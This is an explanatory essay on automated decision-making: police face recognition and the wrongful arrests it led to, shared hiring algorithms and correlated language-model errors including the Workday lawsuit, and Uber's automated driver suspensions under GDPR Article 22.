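According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run around 25,000 of these searches a month. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with a potential match from about 14,000 a month to 3,500. The documents describe this as a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

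Judging either side's case requires knowing how many of the lost leads were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches, so a three-quarters fall in leads might mean that most of the missing candidates were innocent. But real probe images are often blurred, and a blurred photo of the right person may score well below 0.90. If so, the police also lost many good leads. They could have found out by taking cases they had already solved through other evidence and rerunning each search at both thresholds.

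The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office has said that, at the police setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of the laboratory's searches for people who were in the gallery. In the published results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

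Outside oversight came late. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, met regularly with the Home Office and the police but heard about the bias only a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, said the police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

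### How far newer software has closed the gap

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same volunteers and gallery and reported much better results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Across a range of thresholds, the software found every person who was in the gallery and returned no false candidates for those who weren't, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

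Outside that range, some differences returned. At a looser threshold, where 5% of searches produced false candidates, the only significant difference was by age, and people in their twenties had the highest rate (8.2%). At a much stricter threshold, the software found 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of white people and 92.5% of Black people. Much of the gap between ethnic groups in false matches therefore seems to have been a fault of the older software, and better software can reduce it if the police choose a suitable threshold.

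However, a perfect score from 401 people does not rule out errors. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches with the new software, a test with 60 of them would miss the problem about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). Poor images and a gallery of 19 million would also make matching harder. The Home Office planned to try the software in police work in early 2026 and monitor its accuracy and fairness.

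### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Metro Times reports that the police had two blurry surveillance images of the suspect. A blurred face produces a less distinctive template, so more strangers will match it about as well as the culprit does. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that a face recognition search wrongly flagged the driving-licence photo of Robert Williams, who lived in the suburb of Farmington Hills.

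The next check was a photo line-up. The police showed Williams's photo, among others, to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video. The contractor picked Williams. This identification repeated the software's comparison of the video with Williams's face, although it looked like a second piece of evidence.

A line-up can help when the police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his appearance. Suppose a suspect has a one-in-ten chance of being guilty, and a witness would pick him out 80% of the time if he were. If he is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the other five people in the line-up, a witness who has to choose will pick him one time in six. After the witness picks him, the chance that he is guilty is

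(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1/6) ≈ 35%.

A face search, however, selects people because they resemble the culprit. If a witness would pick an innocent lookalike 70% of the time, being picked from the line-up barely raises the chance that the suspect is guilty, to only 11%. A detective or judge who hears that a witness identified the suspect will probably still give the identification a lot of weight.

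A magistrate judge then had to decide whether there was enough evidence for an arrest. Williams's later lawsuit, described in the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, alleged that the detective had misled the judge by omitting important facts from the warrant application. A judge who doesn't know how weak a match is, or what the witness actually saw, has no reason to question the match. Someone could have stopped the case at each stage, but nobody had looked for evidence that didn't depend on the blurred face.

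Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded jail, where he slept on a cement floor. At first he wanted only an apology and a change in the department's policies, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The city agreed to pay him $300,000 in June 2024.

### Arrests without independent evidence

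Police have made other arrests like Williams's. In 2025 The Washington Post examined documents from 23 American police departments with detailed records of their face searches. *Arrested by AI*, the newspaper's summary for the Online Journalism Awards, says that 15 of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people on the basis of a software match, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

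The figure of 15 out of 23 can't be treated as a national rate, because few departments keep such records and those that do may differ from the rest. Police can also arrest the right person without independent evidence. The Post goes too far in its summary when it says there has been "zero scientific testing" of these tools' reliability. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory have both done tests, although the British ones used much clearer pictures than detectives often have.

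Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests face recognition has led to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. Both counts are probably too low, because police often don't tell defendants or their lawyers that they used the software (the Post's reporting, cited by The Daily Record, 2026), and defendants can't challenge a match they don't know about.

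Several people went to court in 2026, including a Tennessee woman named Lipps. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to identify her as a suspect in a bank fraud case. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she spent about six months in jail before the charges were dismissed, and that she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Fargo's police department said it had taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI" before seeking charges. If so, those steps did not reveal the mistake, and their value depends on whether police checked her involvement in the fraud or only her resemblance to the suspect.

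A Kentucky case has produced a clearer legal standard. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages. The ruling does not establish what the detective did, but it gives other officers a personal reason to look for more evidence. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the department already had a policy of treating face recognition matches only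 as leads.

### Detroit's rules on matches and line-ups

Detroit's experience suggests that what officers check matters, not just how many of them approve a match, because reviewers comparing the same photo can all miss a fact it doesn't show. After Williams's arrest, the department required three independent approvals before investigators could use a match and said a match could serve only as a tip, according to its statement in FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition false arrest of man by Detroit police wins settlement*. In 2023 its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after another bad match. She was eight months pregnant, although the surveillance footage showed a suspect who wasn't pregnant.

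The 2024 settlement instead restricts what police can do with a match. A summary by the ACLU of Michigan, which represented Williams, lists the main rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a line-up based only on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
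- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years. The people who run the searches must also tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that makes a result less reliable, such as a poor image. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that a "rigged lineup" led to every wrongful arrest involving the technology in Detroit, so the second rule would have blocked a step in every case.

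Evidence unrelated to appearance can change the odds much more than a line-up does. If phone records would place a guilty suspect near the shop half the time, and an innocent one only 1% of the time, such a record would raise a 10% chance of guilt to about 85%. Its absence would prove little, so detectives would have to keep looking. The rule still leaves room for judgement about what counts as reliable, and a vague physical description could be accepted as "independent" evidence even though it only repeats what the software compared.

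### The police case for face searches

Police forces argue that a match is a lead, and that a search gives them somewhere to start when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. Even Phil Mayor, one of the ACLU lawyers in the Williams case, accepts this use, as long as officers then do "old-fashioned police work". In Britain a trained operator must first compare the photos by eye, and then an investigating officer reviews the match and must look for other evidence. The Home Office says searches can also help identify missing or dead people when other methods won't work. A government guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, gives the example of a sexual assault by two strangers, one of whom police found from doorbell footage.

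The best accuracy figures come from live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. In 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct, and they led to 962 arrests, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. Live systems have an easier task in one respect, because a watch list is usually far shorter than a national database. The figures also don't show how many of the 962 people police would have found anyway. A false alert can still harm the person stopped. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says that after one such alert, London police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

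The evidence of benefit is weaker for searches of stored photos. In Home Office tests, the British police software returned seven times as many correct matches after an upgrade in 2021. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many innocent people officers had questioned. A fair assessment would also compare the searches with detective work done without them. Eyewitnesses and officers who recognise a face from a circulated picture also make mistakes, although they don't look for the closest match among 19 million people, as the software does.

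In 2025, the police inspectorate for England and Wales urged forces to "fully exploit" face recognition searches of stored photos and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. In November 2026, it reported that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that some did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, adds that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases and that some users submitted blurred images or images with several faces.

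A week earlier, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) had announced plans for new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. It said the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. To test both the safeguards and the benefits, the watchdog would need police forces to record the outcome of every search, including when officers questioned people and then cleared them.

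## Hiring software used by many employers

Most job seekers apply to several employers. If one misjudges an application, another may see its merit, so applying elsewhere can partly substitute for an appeal. That protection weakens when employers buy their screening software from the same company. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) reports that over a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same automated candidate screener, HireVue. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which a single disease can wipe out.

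### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a qualified bookkeeper applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and give it the same application, they all get the same result, and the chance is 30%.

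Real systems lie somewhere between. Imagine that the employers use ten different models, but that 20% of qualified applicants have an unusual CV, perhaps with a career break or a foreign degree. Each model rejects 90% of these people and 15% of the others. Each still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants overall, but the share who get ten rejections is

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.15¹⁰ ≈ 7%,

and nearly all of them have unusual CVs. An employer that checked only its own model would find the same 30% error rate in all three cases.

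### How a better algorithm can worsen hiring

Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The two firms' staff make mistakes independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

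In a simple version, one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. A firm's staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise they rank her last. Each firm's chance of hiring her depends on what both firms use:

| | Rival uses its staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm uses its staff | 42% | 36% |
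| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate then falls from 42%, when both relied on their staff, to 40%. Her chance of getting a job falls from 84% to 80%, because a shared ranking gives her only one chance to stand out, instead of the two she had with independent rankings.

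Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will have this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

With these numbers, firms fall into the trap only if the algorithm is between 75% and 84% accurate. Above 84%, both firms gain from sharing it, and below 75%, a firm whose rival used it would do better to keep its own staff. A shared ranking can also limit the damage if evaluators sometimes rank a charming but unqualified candidate first, because only one firm can hire him. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related hiring market and concludes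 that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

### How often models fail the same people

Overall welfare can hold up while the same few people lose every time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this:

share of people whom every system fails ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

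A result of 1 means that systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the example with unusual CVs, any two employers would both reject 18% of qualified applicants, compared with 9% by chance, so the result is 2. For all ten employers, the result is almost 12,000.

The researchers tested models on public datasets because they did not have access to the hiring tools that companies use. In one test, they used US census records to train three models to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, although their accuracy barely changed. The effect was small when the researchers compared racial groups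 instead of individuals, so an audit that compared only those groups would have missed most of it.

Sharing a component doesn't always make systems fail the same people. Tests of systems built on a shared, pre-trained model had mixed results. In tests with photographs, models trained from scratch on one small dataset failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared, much larger model.

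Large language models, which employers increasingly use to read applications, tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so employers that each switch to the best available model may end up with less independent judgements. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together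 exactly.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers filling the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. With a single shared model, the figure would be 75%. Some applicants were poor fits for the job, so the 20% isn't an error rate, but it shows that 20 employers gain little variety by choosing different models.

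Newer models show the same tendency. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from ten providers to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were random, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. Before post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions, the models excluded 5.6% of applicants. After it, they excluded 17.3%.

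Most of this rise seems to come from the models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But the researchers also changed the graduation dates on otherwise identical applications to make the applicant seem either younger than 35 or older than 45. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Their biases on race and sex were less consistent and tended to favour Black applicants and women. All ten models were small enough to run on a single chip, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

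### Whether exclusion by many employers is unjust

Creel and Hellman begin with an employer who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but in their view it doesn't wrong the people it excludes unless it breaks a promise or discriminates, because applicants have no general right to an employer's good judgement. But when many employers apply the same rule, it can shut a person out of most jobs in a field. That can limit the person's income, freedom and social standing, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that predicts performance well may not be justified, since only the employers' own interest supports it.

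Such rules can arise by accident. If the few graduates of Williams College in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees, the model might learn to reject everyone who went there. No law protects Williams graduates as a group, and tests for racial or sexual bias would not detect the problem. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions vary more between employers instead of trying to find every arbitrary rule. They would stop one company's algorithms from dominating a sector and add some randomness to the decisions so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

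Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left out whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An employer that loses its first choice moves down the list, so one rejection need not lead to rejection everywhere, even when employers share a ranking. Raghavan helped develop the two-firm model, and he and Hedden accept that independent algorithms can together make better choices than a single algorithm of the same quality. But they suggest that a single system could regain much of that advantage by combining the scores of many algorithms, if this proves practical.

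Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each employer had one job and applicants could choose among offers, and found further advantages to a shared model. The people who found work got jobs they liked more, since the strongest candidates received several offers. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied to one. When employers chose at random, the first person was about seven times as likely, which favours people with the time to keep applying.

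Hedden and Raghavan's argument refutes the claim that monoculture must leave more people unemployed, but it doesn't settle which people will be unemployed. A bookkeeper can fairly complain if a mistake about her CV keeps her out of work every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to recent performance and new qualifications. That helps people who have a job where they can perform well, but an applicant whom every employer rejects has less opportunity to improve her record.

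They also argue that if one algorithm determines the results, discrimination is easier to detect and remove, and a correction reaches every employer at once. Colorado's benefits system showed that a faulty rule repeats its error until someone fixes it, so this advantage depends on someone having both the access to test the software and the power to change it. Bone and colleagues add that auditing each model separately isn't enough. They want regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match, which no firm can do with only its own data.

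### Recruiters who follow biased recommendations

Ten employers with the same model could still reach different decisions if their recruiters judged for themselves, and even a little independence would help. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting the bookkeeper, but each recruiter has an independent 10% chance of noticing the mistake and inviting her anyway. The chance that all ten turn her down falls from 30% to about 10% (0.3 × 0.9¹⁰). Most companies do have someone who could notice. In a 2024 survey reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review.

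The same researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested whether reviewers resist biased advice. They recruited 528 people online to work through 1,526 hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men to interview. Two of the men were white, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were equally qualified. The researchers added the fifth, who was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Names and membership in student or cultural associations indicated each man's race.

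University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose job candidates first without advice, then with recommendations that seemed to come from an AI. Some recommendations were neutral, some had a moderate racial bias based on tests of real language models, and some were severely biased, favouring one race exclusively. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the bias, whichever group it favoured. With severely biased advice, they followed the recommendations around 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor could be swayed, and previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

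Four of the five men were equally qualified, so participants who followed the advice saved some effort without passing over better candidates. But employers often choose among applicants who are about equally good, and a tie-break that always favours the same group adds up to discrimination. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time would have trouble noticing the pattern. The participants also had no stake in whom they chose, so professional recruiters might take more care.

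Participants who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening candidates were 13% more likely to select those who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough to deal with the problem. If recruiters at ten employers all defer to one model, their reviews add little independent judgment.

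### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American lawsuit over such software is against Workday, whose products many large employers use to process applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

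Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, so Mobley had to explain why discrimination law applied to it. The federal statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday's customers had delegated part of their hiring to its software, which would make the company their agent. If the statutes did not cover Workday, someone in Mobley's position might have to sue 100 employers separately, and each could blame a tool it had not designed.

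In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which allows other applicants aged 40 and over to join. Their claims raise the same question, whether Workday's recommendation system puts older people at a disadvantage, so a shared system makes it easier to challenge many rejections together. Preliminary certification does not establish that the system discriminates, and Workday can later ask the court to undo it.

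Workday then argued that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who were applying for jobs elsewhere. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, Lin called this argument "odd" at a hearing because it would seem to subject the company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world. She rejected it on 22 June 2026 because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

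Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the ruling and Workday's response. The company calls the allegations false. It says its tools make no hiring decisions, consider only job qualifications and not race, age or disability, and are rigorously tested to confirm that they don't harm protected groups.

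However, as in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, other data can stand in for a trait that the software leaves out, as a graduation date does for age. The claim that employers make the decisions resembles UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict, and its strength depends on what recruiters do with the results. A low ranking may do little harm if recruiters read every application, but if they read only the top 50 of 1,000, the software has in practice rejected the other 950. The June ruling did not decide how Workday's customers use the rankings or whether the software discriminates.

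### Why rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to

The cleaner whose benefit claim the software flagged had a legal entitlement, a notice of the decision and a right to have someone review it. The bookkeeper isn't entitled to any particular job, and rejections typically give no reasons. She may not know that software was involved. Experts cited by Claims Journal think this is one reason there are few lawsuits, along with the difficulty of suing over new technology.

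American lenders must explain why they refuse a loan, as Creel and Hellman point out, so someone wrongly recorded as bankrupt can have the record corrected. Employers generally don't have to explain why they reject an applicant. If the software misreads the bookkeeper's dates as a five-year gap in her career, she will probably never learn of it and will send the same CV to the next employer.

Employers have little reason to reconsider the applicants they rejected, since they have usually filled the job with someone acceptable. Like bail judges, they never see how the people they turned away would have done. Without appeals, there is also no reversal rate that could reveal errors. If the bookkeeper persuaded one employer to reconsider, the other nine rejections would stand. Only the software company could correct the mistake for all ten, but she has no dealings with it and may not know its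 name.

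## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how Uber may shut drivers out of its app. With some exceptions, it forbids a company to leave a decision that seriously affects someone to a computer alone. Two long disputes between Uber and its drivers concerned what counts as "alone". Four drivers sued the company in Amsterdam, and more than 170 French drivers took part in a complaint that led to a fine of €824,990,000 in August 2026.

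### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud in drivers' behaviour and suspended some of the accounts where it found them, which left those drivers unable to receive trips. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, gives two examples: needless detours that raised the fare, and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) adds a third, repeated cancellations within a short time. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, to permanent removal if they persisted.

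All these signs can have innocent explanations. A driver in Lyon might take the long way round three times in one evening because the police have closed a bridge. If the software has no record of the closure, the trips look like three attempts to overcharge. Ratings can mislead too, especially for new drivers. Two one-star ratings reduce an otherwise perfect average from 5.0 to 4.6 over 20 trips, but only to 4.98 over 500.

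The four drivers who sued had each received a message from Uber saying it had deactivated their account for fraud. In three of the messages, Uber did not say what the driver had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case. Uber told all four that the decision was final. The driver in Lyon could easily prove that the bridge was closed, but only if he knew which trips had aroused suspicion.

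PersonalData.IO, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that drivers got no warning and no chance to appeal. Uber says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. Both statements could be true, since the fine concerns events from 2018 to 2022 and Uber is describing its current policies.

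### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a company makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. A film recommendation would not normally have such an effect, but closing a driver's account does because it ends a contract and cuts off a source of income.

The article has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. Outside these exceptions, a human must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect, while they can still override it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the computer may decide first, but the person has the right to state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

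The article is worded as a right, but Biber notes that European regulators interpret it in their guidelines as a general prohibition. Under a prohibition, a company breaks the law with its first unlawful suspension, whether or not the driver objects. This matters because nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they could ask for human intervention, according to a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

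### The risk team in Kraków

The four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, filed their case in October 2020. Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's output, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* explains.

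In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers. WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, says the court had no examples or figures of cases in which employees spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

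Interviewing a driver is reasonable evidence of human review, though the interviewer can listen and still follow the software. A reviewer who never calls drivers might clear many of them after studying a map. The team's record of overrides would have been more informative. If 1% of the software's flags were wrong and the team caught every error, the chance of it confirming 500 flags in a row would be about 0.7% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). Such a run would suggest that the software was almost perfect or that the team wasn't really checking. Uber was in the best position to produce these figures, so it was fair to count the lack of evidence against the company.

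The drivers also wanted to know how the software had judged them. Uber argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. This is a legitimate worry, but the court held that it did not justify withholding everything. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on this and two related rulings, Metikoš (2023) says companies must disclose which factors they considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons.

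However, the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and that the person affected needs an explanation just as much. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch ruling, a company that adds a serious human review avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain, so the fourth driver, having been interviewed, had no right to an explanation either.

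The other three drivers won, but they did not immediately get what they had asked for. Personnel Today reported that in October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### The French complaint and the fine

The French drivers went to a regulator instead of a court. In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on their behalf to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The case passed to the Dutch data protection authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch investigation began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

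The complaint led to three fines. The first, €10 million in December 2023, was for giving drivers too little information, and the second, €290 million in July 2024, was for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. Only the third, in August 2026, dealt with the suspensions.

The Dutch authority found that software alone had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". This finding goes further than the 2023 ruling, in which the court accepted that Uber had a risk team but doubted that its work mattered. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

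European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine was roughly €1.78 billion. The actual fine was 1.85% of turnover.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It says fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal. It also says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes removals for other reasons and temporary suspensions by the software. Neither side has published a total for the temporary suspensions.

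If the courts accept Uber's account of permanent removals, the authority will lose an important part of its case. The temporary suspensions would remain, and their brevity could affect whether the harm was significant, but not whether a human made the decision. A driver who normally earns €120 a day would lose €360 in three days, which some could absorb and others would need for rent. Uber's denial may be harder to maintain after its statement to DutchNews. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone. The words may be a journalist's paraphrase, but they imply that it once did.

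Suspending first and investigating later has a practical justification, because a dishonest driver can cheat more passengers while a case waits for a reviewer. To avoid that delay, Uber would need reviewers on duty day and night. A company that considers this impossible could argue that instant suspension is necessary for its contract with drivers, but it would then owe every suspended driver a human review on request.

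Uber has appealed. As of October 2026, there was no final court decision and Uber had stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities.

### Three ways to review the same flag

Suppose Uber's software flags a driver in Lyon for taking three detours, and the company sends the flag to a reviewer before suspending him. The reviewer has hundreds of flags to get through and clicks "approve" without opening the file. The decision is still solely automated because the reviewer's involvement was only token.

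A more careful reviewer reads the file, looks up the bridge and realises that the driver did nothing wrong. She can add a comment on her screen, but the suspension goes ahead whatever she writes. This decision is also solely automated because, as Metikoš explains, the regulators' guidelines require the person who intervenes to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision.

The third reviewer has half an hour, calls the driver and can cancel the suspension. If she weighs what he tells her, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not prohibit it, even if she wrongly disbelieves him and confirms the suspension. The article regulates how a company reaches a decision and doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. The driver would have to rely on other rights, such as those in his contract or the GDPR's right to have inaccurate personal data corrected.

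A reviewer who has plenty of time and full authority but always agrees with the software is harder to classify. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to be able to overrule the software and to do so when the case warrants it. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were free to reject any suggestion and still followed many of the wrong ones. A court can check a reviewer's job description and caseload much more easily than whether she paid attention.

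### When the score is the decision

If Article 22 applied only to the final decision, two companies could avoid it by dividing the work. The first would calculate a score and say it had decided nothing, while the second would have an employee reject everyone with a low score and say that a human had decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first judgment on the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to pay what they owe. In 2018 a person with a negative score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. The company described its method only in general terms and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions about anyone, because any harm came from lenders who acted independently.

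The court rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have to explain a refusal, because the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would deny having made a decision. Workday similarly says that its customers make the hiring decisions, although the test under American discrimination law is different.

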